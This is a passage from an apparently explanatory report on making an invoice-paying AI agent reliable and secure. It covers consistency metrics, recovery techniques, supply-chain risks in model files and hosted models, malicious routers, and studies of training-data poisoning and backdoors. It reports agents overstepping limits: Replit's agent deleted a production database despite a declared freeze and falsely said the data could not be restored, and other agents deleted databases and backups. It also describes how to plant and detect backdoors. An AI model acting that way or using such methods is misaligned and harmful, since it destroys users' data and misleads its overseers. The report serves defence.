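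*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced a measure that separates the two. The measure, pass^k, is the chance that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. With k = 8, the first agent scores 80% and the second 0.8^8, or 17%. The second agent would score almost 100% on an older measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits writing code, where tests can pick out the attempt that works, but not tasks like paying an invoice, where a company can't make several attempts and keep only the best one.

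To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs and k = 3, all three runs succeeded in 4 of the 10 possible groups, so the estimate is 0.4. Cubing the 80% success rate would instead give 0.51, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the 2024 model GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* when each was run once, but on only 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs of the same task. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, the second figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been more reliable on some tasks than on others. The eight-run score, an example of the measure called pass^k, doesn't show which tasks those were. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*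 (2026) raises this objection and compares repeated runs task by task instead. A company changing its model would be sensible to do the same, since the overall score could stay level while results on foreign tax invoices got worse.

Newer models have improved less in consistency than in accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the latest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

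The consistency score for each task is (2q − 1)^2, where q is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because both are predictable. Four successes and one failure score 0.36. Consistency was low for every model. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well an agent predicts its own failures, rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can find more ways to do a task.

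Most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than earlier models' did. On GAIA, though, they have not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, so the invoice company shouldn't use the agent's confidence to decide which payments a person reviews. On the airline tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, although recent models broke the rules much less often and severe violations were rare.

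Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge the violations and ran each benchmark with only one harness, and another harness might give more consistent results. Models released since mid-2026 may also be more consistent. But gains over two years have been small, so a company would do well to measure the consistency of newer models on its own invoices.

### Errors that pass between agents

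Splitting the run among several agents adds handovers, and at each one a mistake can become the next agent's input. The largest collection of such failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, in three groups: faults in system design, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the result. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the MAST team's view that better base models "will be insufficient" to address all 14, because capable agents can still fail in a badly organised system.

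*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in systems whose agents estimated probabilities. In a chain of agents, the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, yet the chain ended in a confident estimate. In a group whose agents criticised one another's answers, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. The second failure shows why the voting described above works only if the voters don't see each other's answers.

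These taxonomies do not measure failure rates. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for instance, examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so its results do not show how often the same lapses occur in runs that end in a correct one.

### Recovery in the invoice run

Engineers have long used a few techniques to keep one failed step from ruining a long process, and they also work for agents. They would apply to the 12-step run for the 38 chairs as follows.

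| Step | Technique | How it works there |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Read the email, extract the invoice data | Validation | Code checks that the lines add up to the total |
| 3–4. Find the supplier record, compare the bank account | Validation | Code requires the two account numbers to be identical |
| 5–6. Find the order, compare quantities and prices | Validation | Code flags 38 chairs against 40 |
| 7–8. Look for an explanation, work out the amount due | Validation, checkpoint | Code recalculates 38 × €150 = €5,700, and the harness saves the results |
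| 9. Look for an earlier payment | Validation | Code searches the ledger for the invoice number |
| 10. Get approval | Human gate | A manager sees the invoice, the order and the email about the damaged chairs |
| 11. Schedule the payment | Idempotent action, compensating action | A repeated request pays only once, and staff can cancel before the due date |
| 12. Record the payment | Idempotent action, compensating action | A repeated entry has no effect, and a reversing entry corrects a wrong one |

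Validation between steps plays the role of the checker in the earlier calculation. Ordinary code is the best choice wherever a rule is exact, because it doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the model. But it can only confirm some things. For example, it can confirm that the amounts are consistent, but not that the email about damaged chairs refers to this delivery.

A checkpoint is a saved state from which a run can resume. If the harness crashes during step 9, a new one can load the results of step 8 without reading the invoice again, similar to how Anthropic's hosted agents resume from their session log. The harness should validate the results before saving them, or every restart will load the same mistake. Loading a checkpoint doesn't undo anything the agent has done in other systems. If the payment has already gone out, resuming from step 8 won't return the money, and the agent may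 well pay again.

An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once, so a workflow can repeat it safely. Payments need this property because the harness may have to resend a request after a broken connection without knowing whether the first one went through.

The usual way to prevent duplicate payments is to give each payment a key, such as the supplier number joined to the invoice number, plus the instalment number if the company pays in instalments. The payment system stores the key with the outcome. If a second request has the same key, the system returns the stored outcome without paying again, or refuses the request if the amount differs. The identifier of the model's tool request, such as "call_4", cannot serve as the key because a retry may have a new one. The system must also store the key and schedule the payment as a single operation, since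 a crash between the two would again leave it unclear whether the payment was made.

A compensating action offsets something that has already happened. Until the due date, the company can cancel the scheduled payment. After that, it has to ask the supplier for a refund or a credit, which the supplier may be slow or unwilling to give. Scheduling payments for the due date instead of sending them at once therefore gives the company time to find mistakes at no cost. A bookkeeper corrects a wrong entry with a second, opposite entry, so the record shows both the error and its correction.

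Where no reliable compensating action exists, a person should approve the action before it happens. The €10,000 rule requires such approval, but the €5,700 payment falls below that threshold. The company might still want approval here, because the payment depends on how the agent interpreted an email. The harness has to enforce the approval requirement, and the manager has to read the documents before approving.

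### Deletions without an attacker

The best-documented examples of what happens without these techniques involve databases. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security software for AI. Individual cases are more instructive than the total, which is little help in estimating how likely such accidents are without the number of agents in use.

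In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a production database on the ninth day of building an application for Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. The deletion removed 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr says that Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. It later described this as panic, but a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence of the cause. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he tried anyway and recovered it.

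The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, and nothing in the software enforced it. Testing and live use also shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. Either a gate in the harness that held back destructive commands or a separate test database would have stopped the deletion. Replit then introduced a separate test database, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. The existing rollback limited the damage once Lemkin stopped relying on what the agent said about it. Replit now makes users type "restore" before a backup replaces the live data, which is sensible because they need help from its support staff to reverse a mistaken restore.

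The second accident happened on 26 February 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". He explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata, that he had left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform found no existing infrastructure and began to build everything again. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude Code to delete the duplicates.

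While the agent was working through the duplicates, Grigorev copied over an archive from the old computer so it could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file, which listed the real course platform, replaced the current one. The agent then proposed letting Terraform delete everything in its state file, reasoning that Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev thought this logical and did not intervene. The command deleted the automatic backups along with the database, which held two and a half years of coursework. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

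The p^n model describes this accident poorly. Terraform worked as designed, and the final command was catastrophic only because one file was wrong. Validating the list of planned deletions just before the command ran would have caught the error, because the list included a database that was not among the duplicates. Grigorev could have interrupted at any time, but he never reviewed that list, so he was a weak gate. He now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and an automatic job restores one every night to check that it works.

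A deletion at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses, shows the value of a compensating action. In spring 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and the attached backups with a single request, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours. In the hosting company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem and used an access token it had found on the user's machine. Anyone who deleted a database through the host's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program's deletion request took effect immediately. The host, Railway, recovered the data and announced that the 48-hour period now also applies to requests from programs (Railway, 2026).

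Recovery is not always complete. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database in July after mistaking a live system for a test system, and that backups saved only part of the data.

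## Model files and hosted models

When a company measures how well its agent handles invoices, the results apply only to the model the agent was using. Several people between the model's developer and the agent can change that model. The company's ability to check for changes depends on whether it downloads the weights or sends its requests to a hosted service.

### From the developer to the agent

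Suppose the invoice company wants an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The developer trains the model and uploads it to a registry, most often Hugging Face, the largest one. Somebody else fine-tunes it, or trains it further, perhaps on accounting documents. A third person quantises it, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The company may download this third version knowing little about the people who modified the model after its original developer released it.

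| Stage | Who could change the model or its answers |
|---|---|
| Training | The developer's staff, and people who plant text in the training data |
| Fine-tuning or quantising | Whoever does it, and whoever supplied their data |
| Upload to a registry | Anyone who controls the publisher's account, and the registry's operator |
| Download | Anyone who has taken over the name that the company's code asks for |
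| Loading | The author of the file, if its format can run code |
| Hosted service | The provider, which can replace the weights or change the instructions and filters around them |
| Router | Its operator, who can alter both the request and the answer |

A published hash lets the company confirm that it downloaded the file the publisher uploaded, and a digital signature can show who the publisher was. Neither can detect whether the file was already harmful when the publisher uploaded it.

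### Files that run code when they load

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of tampering: malicious code in a model's files and hidden behaviour in its weights. The code is the more immediate danger because it can run as soon as a program loads the file, with all of that program's access.

Loading a model file can run code if the format stores instructions for rebuilding the model. When a program saves a model, it turns the objects in its memory into a file, and another program later rebuilds them. Pickle, a Python format, stores instructions for doing this. The instructions can import and call a function, which is useful for complicated objects. But the file's author chooses the function, so loading a pickle file from a stranger amounts to running a program they wrote.

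A safetensors file stores only data. It starts with a list of the name, size and position of each of the model's tables of numbers (its weights), followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instructions to carry out. The code that calculates with them comes from a separate library, which the company chooses. A repository may contain code files alongside the weights, so the company needs to check those too. Safetensors does not protect against hidden behaviour in the weights, because those weights are valid numbers like any others.

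Pickle is still in use. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in place, according to *PickleBall* (2025).

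A restricted loader offers some protection by letting a pickle file call only functions on an approved list, but harmless models sometimes need other functions. *PickleBall* describes such a loader, and Qin and colleagues report that it refused 51 of the 252 harmless models in its own evaluation. Such refusals give users a reason to turn the protection off.

### What registry scans have found

Scanners read a model file before anyone loads it and flag suspicious instructions. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reported on three months of scanning a copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese company Ant Group. The scans found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Of the models, 76 used pickle and 15 used a feature of Keras, another machine-learning library, that lets a model carry custom code. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024)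 found 14 models that ran a payload and reported that Hugging Face had flagged only 38% of the files that used unsafe formats.

These are small numbers for a registry of that size, but they include only what the scanners could recognise. Recent results also show that warnings can be unreliable. In Qin and colleagues' sample, Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 pickle files and none for another 685. It rated 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as deserving caution and 21 as unsafe. Qin and colleagues count all 21 "unsafe" ratings as false alarms. About a third of the results were "caution", which left the decision to the user. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files in their tests.

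Scanners can also miss pickle data that a machine-learning library finds and loads from a part of a packaged file where the scanner doesn't look. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on such files, and none could scan them. They also found an indirect way for a file to refer to a function. One scanner passed every file that used this method, another could not process the files, and PickleScan flagged them all.

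The DITTO scanner works out what a file's instructions would do without running them, then checks whether a real model would need them. It caught all 92 malicious files in its developers' benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The developers also chose the benchmark's attacks, so DITTO may do less well against attacks nobody has thought of yet. The invoice company's simplest option is to accept only safetensors files. If it must use pickle, it can load the file in a sandbox without access to the payment system's key.

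### When a model's name changes hands

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's account name and a title, and software often downloads a model by this name alone. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when a publisher deletes an account, someone else can register the account name and upload a different model under the old title. Any program that still uses the old name then downloads the new owner's model.

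Transferring a model to another account is safer at first, because Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address. But the redirect stops if the old account no longer exists and someone registers its name again and uploads a model with the same name. SC Media notes that this kind of takeover is less likely to arouse suspicion, since the model may have been available the whole time.

Unit 42 registered some abandoned names to demonstrate the problem. It found "orphaned" models, whose original publishers had gone, in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*, open-source projects may also be exposed. Google responded by scanning its catalogue for orphaned models every day. The demonstration doesn't show how often criminals take over names this way.

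A company that has already chosen its model can solve the problem by pinning, which means including the hash of the exact version in the download request. A new owner of the name then cannot supply a different file, and the download fails. The company can also keep its own copy, which protects it against deletion too.

### Backdoored weights

Someone can put a backdoor in a model's weights by training the model on examples that pair a trigger with the hidden behaviour, mixed with ordinary examples without the trigger. The model learns both responses. The backdoor contains no code for a scanner to find.

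Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor, because test inputs almost never contain the trigger. A backdoored model could process hundreds of test invoices correctly and still skip the bank-account comparison on an invoice that contains the attacker's trigger.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes backdoors. They trained models to repeat a hostile sentence, or to write insecure code, when a trigger appeared. They then trained the models on good examples, rewarded good behaviour, and trained them to behave well on prompts designed to bring out the bad behaviour. The backdoors survived, and the last method made them harder to detect. A developer therefore cannot assume that later training has removed a backdoor. The experiment did not measure how common backdoors are, because the researchers planted these themselves.

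*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer method removed backdoors better than earlier ones in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. The method disturbs the model's internal signals during training.

### Scanning weights for backdoors

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers built to find backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner has the model generate text freely under 510 different settings and looks for recurring fragments. It then places each fragment before ordinary questions and checks for three signs of a real trigger: the model processes the fragment largely separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer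 differs from the usual one. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The scanner needs the model files and enough computing power to run the model, but no further training. A registry or a company that has downloaded the weights can therefore use it, but a customer of a closed hosted model cannot.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13. The false-alarm rate matters a lot on a registry, where presumably almost every model is clean. If 10 models out of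 10,000 had backdoors and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag about nine models with backdoors and about 100 clean ones.

The final step scored the fixed-sentence backdoor by how alike the answers were, and the other backdoor by the share of code with security flaws. The tester therefore needs some idea of what to measure, even though the search for triggers requires no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. To check a model for the invoice agent, someone would probably have to write a score for payment decisions. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, or use a trigger that varies with the context.

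*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that backdoored models reveal their training examples. The model's backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 short texts that the model produced freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test used a single setting instead of Microsoft's full procedure, so it doesn't show that the procedure fails, but it does suggest that memorised text reveals little about triggers that depend on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal signals when they already knew the hidden behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

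Defenders may also be able to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The researchers fixed the rule before creating these backdoors, which makes the result more convincing, but both models were small by current standards. In eight further models trained with a penalty, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although it still ranked first in some individual part of the weights.

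Another approach is to monitor the model's internal signals while it works. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that recognised when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, scoring a triggered case higher than a normal one more than 99% of the time. Such a classifier could stop a bad action even if nobody had found the trigger. However, the researchers knew that these models had backdoors, and the signal may look different in another model or in one trained to avoid the classifier.

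A clean scan is therefore some evidence that a model is safe, but it isn't enough for a company to trust the model with payments. The rule limiting the payment tool to accounts in the supplier record works even if the model's weights contain a backdoor.

### Hosted models that change without notice

A company that uses a hosted model avoids loading an unknown file but cannot inspect the weights or keep a copy. Each request names the model by either an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time, or a snapshot name, which refers to one fixed version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives "gpt-4o" as an example of an alias and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" as an example of a snapshot. Software that uses the alias can start behaving differently without any change to its code.

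*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model providers disclose about such changes. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a list showing which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. The alias "deepseek-chat" moved through ten documented releases in 19 months. Eight providers kept public release notes, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety. One person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence. The scores measure disclosure, so a low score doesn't show that a provider changes its models more often.

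Using a snapshot name is the closest equivalent to pinning a model file by its hash, but it is weaker. The provider can still change a safety filter or the hidden instructions sent with each request without changing the weights. Faults in the provider's systems can also change the answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li note in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) that one of these bugs misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic says it did not investigate until late August because users' early reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

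The same model can also behave differently from one host to another. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven companies that host other developers' models, and only Together AI disclosed how many bits it used to store each model's weights. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not apply. The invoice company should therefore repeat its tests when it changes host, even if the model's name stays the same.

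Providers eventually withdraw snapshots too. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until September. Pinning a hosted model delays the change and gives a company time to test the replacement.

### Regression tests for a changing model

A regression test checks that something that used to work still does. For the invoice agent, the company could keep a fixed set of old invoices with known correct outcomes, including duplicates, foreign tax invoices and invoices with forged account details. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running such a set whenever the provider, model version or prompt changes, and after major changes to the documents the system searches. The tests should check for breaches of the rules rather than identical wording, since a model can phrase a correct answer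 in many ways.

Chishti and colleagues propose a separate pass mark for each kind of risk, so that better results on ordinary invoices do not hide worse results on forgeries. An update that fails any category waits until someone reviews it. They tried 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, and the output varied more between models on tasks that required structured data than on database and login code. One newer model wrapped its output in extra fields, which could easily break a harness that expects a fixed format.

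They also saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, and took this as a sign of a silent change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the difference could just as well have been chance. The invoice company should therefore run each test invoice several times. It also needs to run the set on a schedule, because nothing would alert it to a silent update.

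### Checking which model answered

Regression tests can show that a hosted model's behaviour has changed, but not which model produced the answers. The model name in the reply doesn't prove it either, because the provider supplies that name. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one in its published safety evaluation. The hosting company Replicate came closest. It identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, but a customer who sees only the replies still has to trust that the host is running the version it names.

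*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a dishonest or careless seller could replace the advertised model with a smaller one from the same family or a quantised copy, both of which cost less to run. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three of the services in depth. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the three resellers.

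Zhang and colleagues then compared the answers with "fingerprints", patterns typical of particular models. Of the 24 model connections tested, 11 failed the check and three more differed substantially from the official model. A failed check shows that the service doesn't reproduce the official model, but the cause may be instability rather than the use of a different model. Even a match with another model is only probabilistic evidence of substitution, and it doesn't prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

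*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reports that fingerprints also fail to detect quantised copies, and offers a statistical test for these as well as for fine-tuned and fully replaced models. Any such comparison needs a trusted reference. A company can run its own copy of an open-weight model, but for a closed model it has only the developer's official service. Contracts may also restrict testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly extend to it.

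### Routers between the agent and the model

A router forwards an agent's requests to one of several model providers, so a company can switch models while keeping one account and one bill. An agent's encrypted connection normally runs all the way to the provider, but here it ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, point out that the router therefore holds the whole exchange in readable form, including the tool requests the model sends back.

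A malicious router could change a tool request after the model has written it, and the harness could not tell. The payment tool described earlier has no field for a bank account, so a router could not insert one, but it could still change the supplier or the amount in a request that looks valid. Code that compares the payment with the purchase order would catch many of these changes. The danger is greater for coding agents because, as *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) notes, the altered answer may contain commands that the agent runs.

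*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and shops and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine of the 428 inserted malicious code, and two used triggers to avoid detection. Seventeen touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency using a planted wallet key. These are cheap or free services, so the 2% that inserted code is weak evidence about established commercial gateways.

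An honest router operator can cause the same harm if it buys access from a dishonest one or runs compromised software. Users of LiteLLM, an open-source package for connecting to many models, ran compromised software in this way. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoy routers to see who would use them. The decoys handled two billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running without asking for approval.

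Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a customer can install: blocking any tool request that a policy doesn't allow, screening answers for anomalies, and keeping a log that nobody can alter. Xie and colleagues say that attackers can evade each of them, and none can protect secrets that a router has already received. Keeping credentials out of the context, as Anthropic's hosted agents do, exposes fewer secrets to a router.

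Xie and colleagues propose instead running the part of the router that handles readable text inside a hardware enclave, an area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or modify. The hardware signs a hash of the code in the enclave, and the agent's computer checks it against the expected hash before sending anything. Their version has 851 lines of trusted code, adds about six milliseconds to a request, and blocked all the router attacks they tested. The protection depends on the hardware being sound and on somebody having audited the code, because the hash proves only which code is running. The router's operator can still see the length and timing of messages. For most companies, connecting directly to the provider is simpler and means they don't have to trust a router's operator.

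### Protecting weights from theft

Closed models have value only as long as their developers keep the weights secret. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the provider's filters or monitoring, and can search in private for weaknesses to exploit in agents that run on the same model.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. They proposed five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The usual measures are to store the weights in few places, give few people access, and require a second person's approval for sensitive actions.

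Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the secure system, which makes a file as large as a model slow to steal. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying it out takes more than 11 days, which gives the developer time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. Developers publish little detail about their defences, partly because it would help thieves, so outsiders have to take most of these protections on trust.

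## Training data, retrieved documents and stored memory

Someone without access to a model's weights can still influence an agent through the text it learns from or looks up. This text is kept in three stores, which differ in who can write to them and how long a bad entry lasts.

| Store | Who can write to it | How long a corruption lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose public text the developer collects, and whoever supplies fine-tuning examples | As long as anyone uses the model | Train again, or go back to an earlier model |
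| Document collection | Staff, suppliers and connected software | Until somebody corrects or removes the document | Restore the earlier version |
| Memory | The agent, out of what it has read | Until the entry expires or somebody deletes it | Delete the entry and every note that relies on it |

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, of the text used in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. That would make larger models harder to attack, because they train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

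Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and runs with more or less clean text. They planted a harmless backdoor, which was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

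The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor was about as strong in both.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but planted examples of it complying after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

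Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that altered payments might need many more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models, so the result makes attacks on frontier models more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents would be enough.

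The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves. Anthropic argues that getting text into that data has always been the attacker's main difficulty, more than the number of documents needed.

### Later work on pretraining

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often planted text would get through. They simulated comments on web pages instead of posting any. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and the filters that remove low-quality text kept 5.5% of what was left:

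```
0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013
```

So about 0.13% of attempts to plant text would succeed. Planting 250 documents would take attempts on between 100,000 and a million pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. They also tested a defence in which a model rewrites the training text. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted false claims remained, presumably because they read like ordinary sentences.

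Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a danger more relevant to agents, that poisoned pretraining text could make a model issue an attacker's command. They pretrained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to train each one as an agent that issues computer commands. When 0.1% of the text (roughly half a million documents) was poisoned, the backdoor survived the clean training. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model produced the attacker's command in 51% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test prompts. With the other trigger, the figures were about 2% and 10%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

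None of the runs with 250 documents produced the command. With 2,500, one run of the largest model produced it on 1.4% of prompts. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't apply to this more complicated behaviour, at least in models of this size.

The two studies found opposite trends as models grew. Hu and colleagues found that the attack worked better in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found that later training removed more of it in larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The studies tested different behaviours, and all the models were small, so neither trend is a safe guide to frontier models.

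An attacker may also want to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage by how much more poorly a model predicts clean text. If ε is the poisoned share of the training data, the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, is roughly

```
Δ ≈ C × ε^a
```

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. For general damage, then, the share matters, and a few hundred documents in a huge collection would do very little.

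Developers can prefer trusted sources, give anonymous web text less weight and screen for suspicious documents. If a small number of planted documents is enough to poison a model, screening has to catch nearly all of them. A filter that catches 95% of 5,000 planted documents still lets 250 through. Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. The invoice company has no control over pretraining data, so it depends on such checks too.

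### Poisoned fine-tuning data

The company does control the data it uses for its own fine-tuning. If it trains a model on 1,000 old invoices and its clerks' decisions about them, ten poisoned examples could be enough to change the model's behaviour. *PoisonForge* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 2 billion to 32 billion weights on data that included ten poisoned examples, 1% of the total. On average, the planted behaviour appeared in 38.8% of the cases where the attacker wanted it, with no consistent link to model size. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original models' scores.

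*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested filters on a mix of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones from a collection of mathematics problems. Most filter settings found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half.

Such backdoors are also difficult to remove afterwards, and *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) states that nobody yet knows how to do so effectively in a deployed model. Some methods have worked in experiments, but going back to a model from before the bad data arrived is simpler. The company should therefore keep the previous model and the exact data used to train each version. Before switching models, it should run both on the same test invoices, including cases where a dishonest clerk or supplier would gain from a wrong decision.

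### How retrieval works

A model can't read a company's whole archive for every invoice, so the harness finds the relevant parts first. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It usually takes four steps:

1. **Split.** Software cuts each document into passages of perhaps 100 words.
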